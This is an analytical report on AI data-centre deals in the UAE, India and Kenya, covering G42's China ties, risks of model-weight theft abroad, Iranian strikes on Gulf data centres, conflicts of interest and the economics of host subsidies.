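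G42 worked closely with Chinese companies before it turned to American ones. In 2020 it opened a Covid testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, and ran trials of a vaccine from the state-owned drug maker Sinopharm. G42 also worked with Huawei, and its investment fund bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the CIA and other American agencies had warned about this work. Officials feared that G42 could pass American technology, or the genetic data of millions of people, to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42. G42 denied the allegations. By then it was removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments.

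Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came with written assurances on security, trade rules and the responsible use of AI, which the companies described as a binding agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. Brad Smith joined G42's board. According to The New York Times, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Reuters reported that the terms also barred Chinese companies from using the technology to train models, and that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the rules.

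The London clause is valuable because Microsoft would not have to sue a royal-controlled company in the UAE's courts. But the arrangement made Microsoft responsible for enforcement. Microsoft owned part of G42 and sold it cloud services, so accusing G42 of a breach would have damaged Microsoft's own investment. Outsiders cannot read the agreement, and it is unclear how far the assurances extend beyond Microsoft's technology to chips that G42 buys for itself.

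A year and a half later, when the Commerce Department approved the first exports to G42 in November 2025, the State Department hinted at continuing concern about sending sensitive technology to the UAE. *Just Security* suggests that the concern may have reflected G42's reported ties to Huawei, and notes that members of Congress were repeating the intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE and China. These are reasons to inspect G42 closely, but they do not show that it broke its promises.

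The newer Emirati assurance, that G42 will become an American company, is vague because the July rule did not define what that means. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), said becoming American could require moving the headquarters, placing G42 under an American parent or changing its shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its access without restructuring G42, and she expects the "gray area" to last as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk. Moving the headquarters alone would make little difference if Sheikh Tahnoun still appointed the managers.

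### Copying a model at a foreign site

A developer has to store a model's weights wherever it runs the model. Anyone who steals them gets the trained model without paying for the training, and can remove its safety restrictions. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours.

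Weights have already leaked from places that developers did not fully control. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. The employee had access to a local copy, and no spy service was involved. There is better evidence of states stealing AI secrets than of states stealing weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while working in the United States and planning to use them in China.

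Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They concluded that developers could not yet protect weights against the most capable state operations, at home or abroad. Some of these attacks are easier at a foreign site because local contractors guard the doors and maintain the equipment. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, acknowledged part of the problem in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He said protection has to extend to power substations, cable routes and every supplier with remote access to a site's systems.

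OpenAI promises several layers of defence for its foreign partnerships, including security built into the hardware, encryption and monitoring of insiders. It also says nobody will have access to its models or systems without its direct approval. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves a building. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months, which gives defenders much more time to notice.

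These measures work better against hackers than against people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys meant to prove that a protected system is genuine. They showed that this could also undermine the protections on Nvidia chips. The attack requires physical access, which a host or its contractors would have.

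The surest protection is to keep the most valuable weights in the United States. OpenAI could do this, because it reviews each new model before deployment and accepts that some may be too risky for certain sites. But with the Biden rule on exporting weights gone, OpenAI makes that decision itself. It also faces commercial pressure to send its best models abroad, because a host that pays for one of the world's largest clusters will want to run them there. DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026) reports that the site is meant for large-scale training as well as everyday use. If OpenAI trained a frontier model there, the weights would exist in Abu Dhabi before they existed anywhere else.

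### Iran's attacks on data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. On 1 March Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. It also reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The outage affected banks, other businesses and government bodies, according to The National (2026).

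An internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider and summarised in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, gives a slightly different account. One building in Dubai took a direct hit, which put 14 racks of servers out of action and affected five more. A second suffered an indirect hit and a smaller fire. AWS also had to repair the structure, cooling and power supply while the war disrupted shipping and Iran kept attacking, which may explain why the outage has lasted more than six months despite the seemingly low number of damaged racks.

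The later attacks are harder to confirm. At the start of April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack. Press reports identified the premises as an Amazon site, and Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. On 2 April Iran said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the local authorities denied this.

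In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "completely destroyed" an Amazon facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reported the claim. Iran presented the strike as retaliation for an American attack on the building site of a nuclear power plant. Bloomberg compared Iranian photographs with European satellite images and confirmed damage in Zallaq and Askar, but an analyst who examined the images said they could not show how severe the damage was. Clubic nevertheless ran the headline *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* ("Satellite images show Iran did destroy Amazon's data centers"). Better commercial images were hard to get because the US government had asked two American satellite companies to restrict them.

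| Date in 2026 | Place | Confirmed | Claimed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE and Bahrain | Damage to two AWS sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Whether both UAE hits were direct |
| About 1 April | Bahrain | A fire at a company after an Iranian attack | That the company was Amazon |
| 2 April | Dubai | Nothing | Iran's claim to have hit Oracle, which local authorities denied |
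| 18–24 July | Zallaq and Askar, Bahrain | Damage at two data centres that AWS used | Iran's claim of complete destruction |

The lasting damage was to customers' data. In September AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its zones in the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline. Cloud companies keep copies of data in several buildings to guard against a fire or a power cut, but those buildings are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other, so one military campaign can hit several. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another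 region overnight and was fully working again the next day.

#### The threat to Stargate UAE

In early April a Revolutionary Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would respond with the "complete and utter annihilation" of power plants and technology companies with American shareholders in the region. The video with his warning showed the location of Stargate UAE. The site's safety therefore depended partly on an American military decision that neither OpenAI nor the UAE controlled. The site also stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked, according to The Straits Times.

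DataCentreNews UK found no confirmed attack on Stargate UAE as of 7 April, and accounts of the site up to October describe continued construction, not damage.

The threats resumed in October. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting restarted. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who gave finance, shares, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. He was threatening the hosts and investors who supply what developers come to the Gulf to get.

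Emirati officials have responded with plans for interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and some underground buildings. Reuters' sources said the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. In *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues cite an estimate from Integrated Security Systems, which sells such protection, that walls and server shielding add 5 to 7 per cent to a data centre's cost. If the increase applied to the whole $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, it would add $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, not including air defences.

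Spreading the later phases across the country would limit the damage from one strike, but every site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. The National also notes that large training runs work best when the chips sit close together, so dispersal would make the sites less useful for those runs, which need them most.

Defenders of the deals reply that data centres are vulnerable everywhere. In 2021 a Texan pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and a fire in Strasbourg destroyed a data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud, permanently erasing some customers' data. Putting every large cluster in one country is also risky. A developer can copy its models and unfinished training runs to another continent, so in a strike it would lose machines and time but not the work.

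This is a good argument for spreading data centres around the world, but the Gulf is still less safe than other places. The Virginia plotter never got his explosives, while Iran hit several sites within five months. *Just Security* modelled the financial effect of the added risk, assuming a six-month delay, construction costs 10 per cent higher and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the capital cost each year. On those fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. For the full Stargate UAE, the insurance alone would be about $190 million a year. American companies have not left, however. Amazon recently promised up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028.

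### What a host can demand once the site is running

Before construction, a developer can compare hosts and leave if the terms are poor. Afterwards it depends on the building, electricity and permits in one place, so the host can ask for more. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The UAE is well placed to use such leverage. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, which is also why they can build quickly. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, notes that the country does not let companies sign power purchase contracts with generators, so an operator unhappy with the state supplier cannot switch to another.

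The best evidence of how the Emirati government might treat AI operators is its 2010 dispute with BlackBerry. That August, the telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and web services, whose encryption kept the authorities from monitoring them. Three days before the deadline, it said that BlackBerry now complied with its rules and called off the suspension. Neither side published what the company had conceded. The government might similarly demand that an AI operator provide records of users' conversations or change a model's answers about the royal family.

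The host is much less likely to cut off the electricity than to quietly request data. G42 probably owns the chips, so it would bear much of the loss if they stood idle. The Carnegie estimate for a year's delay in the United States is $550 million per 100 megawatts. At that rate, a year without the first 200 megawatts would cost about $1.1 billion. The host would lose almost nothing by quietly requesting data, and the developer might find it easier to agree than to argue.

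Developers can protect themselves with contracts that foreign arbitrators enforce, though arbitration takes months. Spare capacity elsewhere would also protect them, but they lack it. Washington can threaten to stop sending chips, but that threat weakens as more chips arrive. Developers could more easily resist small demands if they agreed beforehand to publish those demands.

### The Trump family's cryptocurrency business

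On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The Trump family had co-founded this cryptocurrency business with Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. Trump's son Eric signed the agreement. The buyers paid half at once, including $187 million to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities, according to *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026). Two senior officers of Tahnoun-backed companies joined World Liberty's board. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, citing company documents and people familiar with it.

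A second transaction followed in May 2025. MGX, which Tahnoun chairs, was to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and would pay with digital tokens issued by World Liberty, each standing for one dollar. World Liberty holds the dollars that buyers pay for the tokens and can earn interest on them. At 4 per cent a year, $2 billion would earn it $80 million for each year that Binance kept the tokens.

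| Date | Business deal | US decision on chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoun-backed company agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | The outgoing Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | MGX chooses World Liberty's token for its Binance investment | The Trump administration withdraws the rule and announces the Abu Dhabi campus |
| November 2025 | None reported | The Commerce Department approves up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
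| July 2026 | None reported | G42 no longer needs a licence |

World Liberty confirmed the investment but called any connection with chip policy "100% false". Its spokesman, David Wachsman, said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the deal and the company had agreed to it for business reasons. The White House said Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and he has no conflict of interest. Its counsel said Witkoff had divested from World Liberty and stays out of official matters that could affect his finances.

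The payments created a conflict of interest, whatever effect they had. The Journal reported that Tahnoun was pushing for American AI chips, and his company was paying the families of the president and a senior envoy. A trust run by Trump's children does little to separate him from a business that enriches his family. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 showed that his companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty, a sum he shared with relatives, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

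The payments do not show that Tahnoun bought a licence. The New York Times investigated the Binance and chip deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The administration also had other reasons for supplying the UAE, and Nvidia and Microsoft wanted looser controls for everyone. G42's first approval was late and small, and Saudi Arabia's Humain got a similar one at the same time without any reported stake in World Liberty.

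The July 2026 rule fits the critics' suspicion better, because Washington gave the UAE much more than Saudi Arabia or Israel and asked for little in return. But the UAE had just helped the United States in a war, which would also explain the favour. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know which officials pressed for each decision and whether they knew about the payments or overruled security advice.

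A lawsuit or congressional subpoenas may make some of this public. On 22 October 2026, J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump and World Liberty on behalf of Circle, a company in which he owns shares and which issues a competing token. He argues that the two Emirati deals broke the constitutional ban on presidents accepting foreign payments without the consent of Congress. Circle said it had no part in the lawsuit. In November, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, called for subpoenas and sworn testimony, and his party will soon have the votes to issue subpoenas.

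The normal safeguard is ethics rules, under which an official with a financial interest in a decision should sell the interest or leave the decision to others. But the main American conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the president, and the public cannot easily check whether an envoy stayed out of a conversation. An independent review of large licences, with published reasons, would help even if every denial is true, because partners and rivals could see why Washington approved the licences.

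### How competition among hosts can weaken safeguards

A safeguard usually burdens the developer, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the host country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secure vault for model weights costs $50 million and prevents an expected $200 million in losses from theft. The host would bear only $20 million of those losses, and the United States and its allies would bear the rest. The vault is worth building overall. But if the project brings the host $300 million and a neighbour will take it without the vault, a host that insists on the vault risks losing $300 million to save $20 million. Each host therefore has a reason to drop the requirement.

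Washington can avoid this by making the same vault a condition of every chip licence. It would bear much of any loss, and no Gulf host can offer a way around US rules while Washington controls the supply of Nvidia chips. But hosts might then compete for exemptions, each asking for the best terms that another has received.

Nobody has documented a developer leaving one host for another because of a strict security condition, and some evidence counts against this risk. The UAE accepted security and reporting conditions in November 2025 instead of turning to China. Anthropic's refusal to build in the Gulf also suggests that a developer can decline a site on its own initiative, at some disadvantage to itself.

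The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule comes closer to an example of competition weakening a safeguard, because it followed Microsoft's warning about losing countries to China, though the administration had other reasons too. The July 2026 easing is weaker evidence, since the Commerce Department did not cite competing suppliers. Saudi Arabia may provide the clearest test. If it obtains licence-free chips by pointing to the UAE's terms, without new limits on who can use the chips, outsiders will be able to see that competition among hosts has weakened a safeguard.

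## The host governments' case for bidding

A government that outbids its neighbours for investment may weaken safeguards for everyone, but it is accountable to its own citizens. It can argue that the investment will go somewhere regardless, and that its citizens should not lose out because it had scruples about competing.

### What hosts hope to gain

Oil states want a source of income that will last longer than oil. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE would use its energy to run data centres at home and sell the computing abroad.

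Other governments talk more about jobs. Nara Lokesh, a minister in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, promised young people "high-value employment opportunities" from a partnership with Google (Jacob, *Google deepens Andhra AI push with hardware assembly, energy projects*). A data centre needs many builders but few permanent staff, so most of the lasting jobs would have to come from suppliers and companies that use the computing.

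Hosts also want dependable access to good models and legal control over their citizens' data, and many want closer ties to Washington. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter in the World Bank's study of AI in developing countries, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), examines the countries that signed the declaration behind Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. These countries tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade far more than the United States relies on them for exports. Washington doesn't have to threaten them, because they already know what they could lose. This doesn't prove that dependence made them sign, and some may simply have wanted the investment. The UAE and India signed, but Kenya is not on the World Bank's list of signatories.

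### Hedging between Washington and Beijing

*Hedging* means keeping working relations with rival powers so that none of them can dictate terms. According to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), many states have done this for decades and see no obvious reason to choose between American and Chinese AI yet. A government that can still buy from Huawei has an alternative when it negotiates with Microsoft, and it loses less if either supplier cuts it off.

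Hedging also has drawbacks. Chips, cloud services and models from different countries may not work well together and can come under conflicting laws. A powerful supplier may also insist that the host choose between suppliers.

The UAE had tried to become a technological "swing state" between the United States and China. Under American pressure it cut AI ties with China in 2023, according to a think-tank report cited in DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, gave up its Chinese hardware and investments. The report overstates the break by saying the UAE cut all its AI ties, since an Abu Dhabi university built a model on Alibaba's Qwen two years later. In return, the UAE gained access to chips that Huawei could not match, but it lost some of the freedom that had made Washington anxious to supply it.

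The UAE spreads its risk through MGX, which holds stakes in competing American developers and a French data centre. These investments protect Abu Dhabi if one company fails or falls out with the emirate, but they would not replace Nvidia's chips if Washington stopped the supply.

### The UAE: capital and energy

The UAE offered land, electricity, investment in American data centres and a break with China. In return, it was promised Stargate UAE and the larger campus around it. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to The National. Few governments could set aside that much electricity for one project.

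So far the UAE has received easier export licences and the November agreements with OpenAI, but not the computing power. In *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), Stan notes that Reuters could not establish whether officials had approved the plan for smaller, dispersed sites, or how the plan would affect the cost and schedule.

Even a finished campus might not make the UAE a major exporter of AI. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that the region is more a consumer of AI than a producer because it still relies on models and expertise from elsewhere. If foreign customers pay OpenAI and OpenAI pays G42 for computing, the UAE's income is closer to rent than to revenue from selling AI. That could still be good income for a country with spare capital and energy.

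### India: a large market

India has more than 1.4 billion people, so a company that wants to lead in AI can hardly ignore it. Google plans to invest $15 billion in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh. The hub will occupy three campuses, and the first phase should open in 2028, according to *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

India's offer includes a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. The state government has also provided land, including 91 acres for a logistics park to support the hub (Peri, 2026, *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park*). Google has broken ground on the one-gigawatt project, according to *Google In Vizag* (Satya, 2026). The computing capacity is not yet available.

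The state has also obtained promises that address common objections to data centres. Google had already committed to pay for the hub's dedicated transmission lines and to add clean energy to the local grid. According to Jacob, Google announced on 1 December 2026 that it would also pay for battery storage, support training in solar power and set up a plant to assemble complete AI computing systems. Assembly captures much less of the value than designing or making chips, but it would give Visakhapatnam some industry beyond the data centre.

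Google can serve Indian users from data centres in other countries, which weakens the bargaining power India gets from its market. India can charge for access to its customers, but it has to give Google another reason to build there. The tax holiday does that. Because it is a general rule, it leaves officials less room for favouritism than a private deal would, but it also goes to companies that would have come anyway.

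### Kenya: the data centre that stalled

Kenya had much less to offer, and its main attraction was geothermal power from Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's information ministry were due to sign a letter of intent for a $1 billion data centre there. The American and Emirati governments had helped to draft the letter, according to TechAfrica News (2024). G42 and local partners would build the campus, which would host Microsoft's Azure cloud service within 24 months. Kenya was to provide land, terms for buying electricity and help with permits.

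The Microsoft-G42 data centre in Kenya had not been built by September 2026. Some outlets reported in May that the project was off, but Microsoft had not formally cancelled it, and the Kenyan ministry insisted that it was "not failed or withdrawn", as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*.

Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. Kenya has about 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and he said that to run the data centre "we would need to shut off power for half the country". But *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the campus was to start at roughly 100 megawatts, about 3 per cent of Kenya's capacity, and grow over the long term to 1,000, or a third. iAfrica's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* is more favourable to Ruto, reporting that the companies' requirement rose from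 60 megawatts to 1,000. He also had a reason to stress electricity, because he was using the project to justify raising $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure.

The other explanation is a dispute over payment. Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to guarantee to buy a fixed amount of computing every year, but it would not commit to as much as they asked, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Officials told Semafor that the Treasury had declined to approve funding in 2025 (*Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*, 2026). By that August, months before Ruto's remark, it was clear that the data centre would not open on time. The payment dispute therefore probably stopped the first phase, while the weak grid would have been a serious obstacle to the later ones.

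The guarantee could have been expensive. If, to use invented numbers, Kenya had promised to buy $100 million of computing a year for ten years and its ministries had used only 40 per cent of it, the government would have paid $60 million a year for computing it didn't use. Microsoft had a commercial reason to ask for the guarantee, since East Africa may not have enough private customers to support a $1 billion data centre, and lenders want guaranteed revenue in countries they consider risky. But the risk would have fallen on a government already short of money.

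In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI promised to rent much of the capacity, but in Kenya the companies wanted the host to make that promise. The terms differed partly because OpenAI can use Emirati computing for customers all over the world, while Olkaria was mainly for East Africa.

Kenya has received more training than infrastructure. In June 2026 it expanded a partnership with Microsoft to teach AI and digital skills in all 47 counties. But in October, Microsoft reportedly told staff that it was closing the engineering operations at its Nairobi development centre, which had more than 450 engineers and product leaders when it opened in 2022. iAfrica's *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (2026) quotes the information minister appealing to Microsoft to protect those jobs. Microsoft attributed the cuts to a global restructuring, and nothing links them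 to the dispute over Olkaria.

### What "sovereign" means in these deals

Governments and companies use *sovereign AI* for anything from a fully national system to a foreign company's servers located in the country. The term is more precise if they specify who owns the chips, who can switch off the service, and whose law applies to the data.

The answers for four projects are below. In each case, the host government could also cut the electricity, and the US government could restrict new chips. The US government could also restrict access to American AI, as the suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

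| Project | Owner of the chips | Companies able to switch off the service | Law that can reach the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle, the planned operators | Emirati and American |
| Google's hub in India | Presumably Google | Google | Indian and American |
| Olkaria, as planned | Not public | Microsoft and G42 | Kenyan and American, plus foreign customers' own laws |
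| Amazon servers at Konza, Kenya, as planned | Amazon, under its usual terms | Amazon | Kenyan and American |

American law appears in every row because the companies involved are American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are abroad. Storing data at home therefore gives a government less protection than it may expect.

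The Olkaria letter shows that hosting a data center can give a government little control over it. The building would have stood on Kenyan land and used Kenyan steam. But two foreign companies, Microsoft and G42, were to design and operate the cloud region, according to the announcement in Renewable Energy Magazine (2024). Kenya would also establish a "trusted data zone", in which data from other countries could remain under those countries' laws "even while stored and resident in Kenya".

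The clause on foreign data has a good defence. A Ugandan bank might refuse to store its records in Kenya if that put them under Kenyan law, so the clause could have brought in customers without weakening Kenya's authority over its own citizens' data. The lack of an alternative operator is harder to defend, because if Microsoft had suspended the service, Kenyan ministries could have been left paying for a data centre they could not run.

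The arrangement with Amazon is similar on a smaller scale. Amazon plans to install racks at Konza, a state technology park outside Nairobi. It would manage the equipment, which connects to one of its cloud regions, according to iAfrica's *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*. This would help Kenyan agencies that must keep data in the country, but it would not give them control of the service.

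Full independence would be very expensive, and the *AI's Political Impact* chapter advises most developing countries against attempting it. A country with its own data centre would still need foreign chips and software. Unlike a company, a government that has promised a national data centre can't build it abroad if it meets local opposition. Duplicating infrastructure in every country also loses economies of scale, which hurts small countries most.

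The World Bank instead recommends using several suppliers for each part of the system, along with open-weight models. Once a government has downloaded such a model, the developer cannot withdraw it. Governments can also build the parts they can run themselves. India's public payment system handled about 70 per cent of the country's digital payments by volume in the year to March 2024, and any private company can build services on it. Neither approach removes the need for imported chips, but both make it harder for one foreign company to dictate terms.

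### What a weak state could give away

The World Bank warns that governments competing for AI investment may undercut each other until the public carries most of the risk and companies take most of the profit. Uzbekistan, for example, offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity. The danger is greater where officials lack the expertise to judge a company's claims and the government is already deep in debt.

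Demand may also fall short. When the American telecoms boom collapsed in 2002, only 2.7 per cent of fibre-optic lines were in use. Customers came eventually, but too late for many of the companies that had borrowed to build the lines. A government that guarantees purchases, or builds power stations for a single data centre, could suffer a similar loss.

The other warning is about corruption, since officials may steer valuable land, electricity and public contracts to firms with political connections. In Indonesia, investigators found that officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre to favour a local company in return for kickbacks, costing the state an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah (less than $10 million). The courts held the officials to account. The case shows that officials can abuse spending on data centres, but it involved an ordinary public contract rather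 than a concession to a frontier developer, so it doesn't show that international bidding makes the abuse worse. The World Bank also cites research from several countries showing that industries with more politically connected firms have lower growth and productivity.

A weak government might accept poor terms now, hoping to raise taxes or renegotiate the price of electricity once the data centre is running. The World Bank calls this version of the hold-up problem the *obsolescing bargain*. Companies expect it and may demand higher returns, commit for shorter periods or share less know-how. The host's advantage may also be temporary, because chips age quickly and the host will need the company again to replace them.

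### What a host loses by refusing to bid

Host governments can reply that they collect no tax from a data centre built in another country. This argument holds if the tax concession determines where the company builds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre would bring a host $100 million in taxes and $30 million in wages and local orders. A full tax holiday gains the host $30 million if the company would otherwise go elsewhere, but costs it $100 million if the company would have come anyway. The holiday is worthwhile on average only if the chance of losing the company without it is above about 77 per cent.

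A government with few other attractions is more likely to be above that threshold. India's market makes it more plausible that some companies would come without a tax holiday, though Indian officials can point out that other countries also want the data centres. The companies and the officials who negotiate with them have little reason to admit that a concession was unnecessary.

A country that declines to bid gives up construction work, possible tax revenue and some influence over the infrastructure, but it can still use AI. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. Farmers can get AI-generated weather forecasts on basic phones, and clinics can use AI to help with screening, without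 a frontier data centre nearby.

Kenya's experience partly supports this view. Since the talks over Olkaria broke down, Amazon has agreed to install its racks at Konza and Oracle has moved closer to opening a cloud region in Nairobi, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. A local developer may build a 60-megawatt data centre. In November 2026 Kenya and the European Union agreed to explore a shared computing facility for start-ups and researchers, though iAfrica's *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* reports that they announced no funding. Kenya has also kept some contact with Huawei, which co-hosted an AI event at Konza. These projects give Kenya more suppliers to choose from, but they are much smaller than the campus it hoped for, and several are only plans.

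Kenya did bid, offering land and electricity, and refused only a guarantee that its budget might not have been able to cover. Nigeria, Egypt and Senegal are now negotiating for large data centres and may face similar demands, according to The Next Web. They could agree to reject such guarantees, but Microsoft could still build in South Africa, where it announced a $329 million expansion in April 2026 and where strong private demand makes a government guarantee less necessary.

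## Do subsidies and threats to withhold investment work?

A host government's bid for investment works only if the offer changes where a company builds, and a developer's threat to withhold investment works only if a government changes its rules to keep it. Research on American states suggests that most subsidies go to companies that would have made the same choice anyway. There is much less evidence on threats, and none of OpenAI's best-known threats clearly changed a law.

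### How a losing bid raises the price

Suppose a company would earn 30 more from a data centre in country A than from the same one in country B (the numbers are invented). If neither government offers a subsidy, the company builds in A. If B offers 80, the company would be 50 better off in B, so A has to offer just over 50 to keep a project it would have won without a subsidy.

| Offers | Company's gain in A | Company's gain in B | Where it builds | What the winner pays |
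|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | A | 0 |
| B offers 80 | 30 | 80 | B | 80 |
| B offers 80, A offers 51 | 81 | 80 | A | 51 |

In the last row, B's bid costs it nothing and the data centre goes where it would have gone anyway, but A's taxpayers have given the company 51.

Whether A should match the bid depends on what the project is worth to its residents. If it is worth 60, A still comes out 9 ahead. If it is worth only 40, A should offer no more than 40, and B can win with an offer of just over 70. B winning would be better overall, because the project creates a total of 80 in B and 70 in A (40 for residents and 30 for the company). Economists who defend subsidy competition argue that the places that gain most will bid most, so companies end up where they do the most good.

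The argument fails if bids don't reflect what residents gain. A minister who wants an announcement before an election may offer 80 for a project worth 40 to the public. A also has to guess how much the company prefers it to B and whether B's offer is real. If the company convinces A that B has offered 80 when it hasn't, the company still collects 51 from A.

### How often subsidies change the decision

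Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates, from 30 American studies, of the share of subsidised companies that would not have opened, expanded or stayed in a place "but for" the subsidy. He concluded that the share is probably between 2 and 25 per cent for typical state and local subsidies, which means that at least three-quarters of the companies would have done much the same without the money.

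The range is wide because many of the studies have flaws that bias their results in a known direction, so Bartik grouped them by likely bias. The medians below come from *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, a summary by the Upjohn Institute, the research organisation where he works. The last column is calculated from the medians by division.

| Studies | Median share of decisions changed | Subsidies paid per decision changed |
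|---|---|---|
| Likely to overestimate the effect | 23.5% | About 4 |
| No obvious bias | 3.4% | About 29 |
| Likely to underestimate the effect | 0% | None changed |
| All | 12.7% | About 8 |

The average subsidy brings slightly more in benefits than it costs at 12.7 per cent, but loses money at 3.4 per cent. More than half of the estimates are in the group that probably overstates the effect, so the lower figure deserves more weight than the overall median.

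In the earlier example of a host's choice, the tax holiday was worthwhile only if the chance of losing the company without it was above 77 per cent. Bartik's highest plausible figure for a typical American subsidy is 25 per cent. A full tax holiday is much larger and should change more decisions, but a government that grants one is assuming that it is about three times as effective as the top of Bartik's range.

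These percentages also measure the effect of one government's offer while the others stay the same. In the worked example, A's offer of 51 passes the "but for" test because without it the company would have gone to B. But it only cancelled out B's bid, and if both governments had withdrawn their offers, the company would still have built in A. Together, governments' subsidies therefore probably change a smaller share of decisions than these percentages indicate.

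### What the winner gets

A subsidy can still be worthwhile if winning a project makes the rest of the local economy more productive. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) tests this by estimating what would have happened in the winning places without the new factory. Comparing those places with the average American county would be misleading, because companies choose places that are already doing well.

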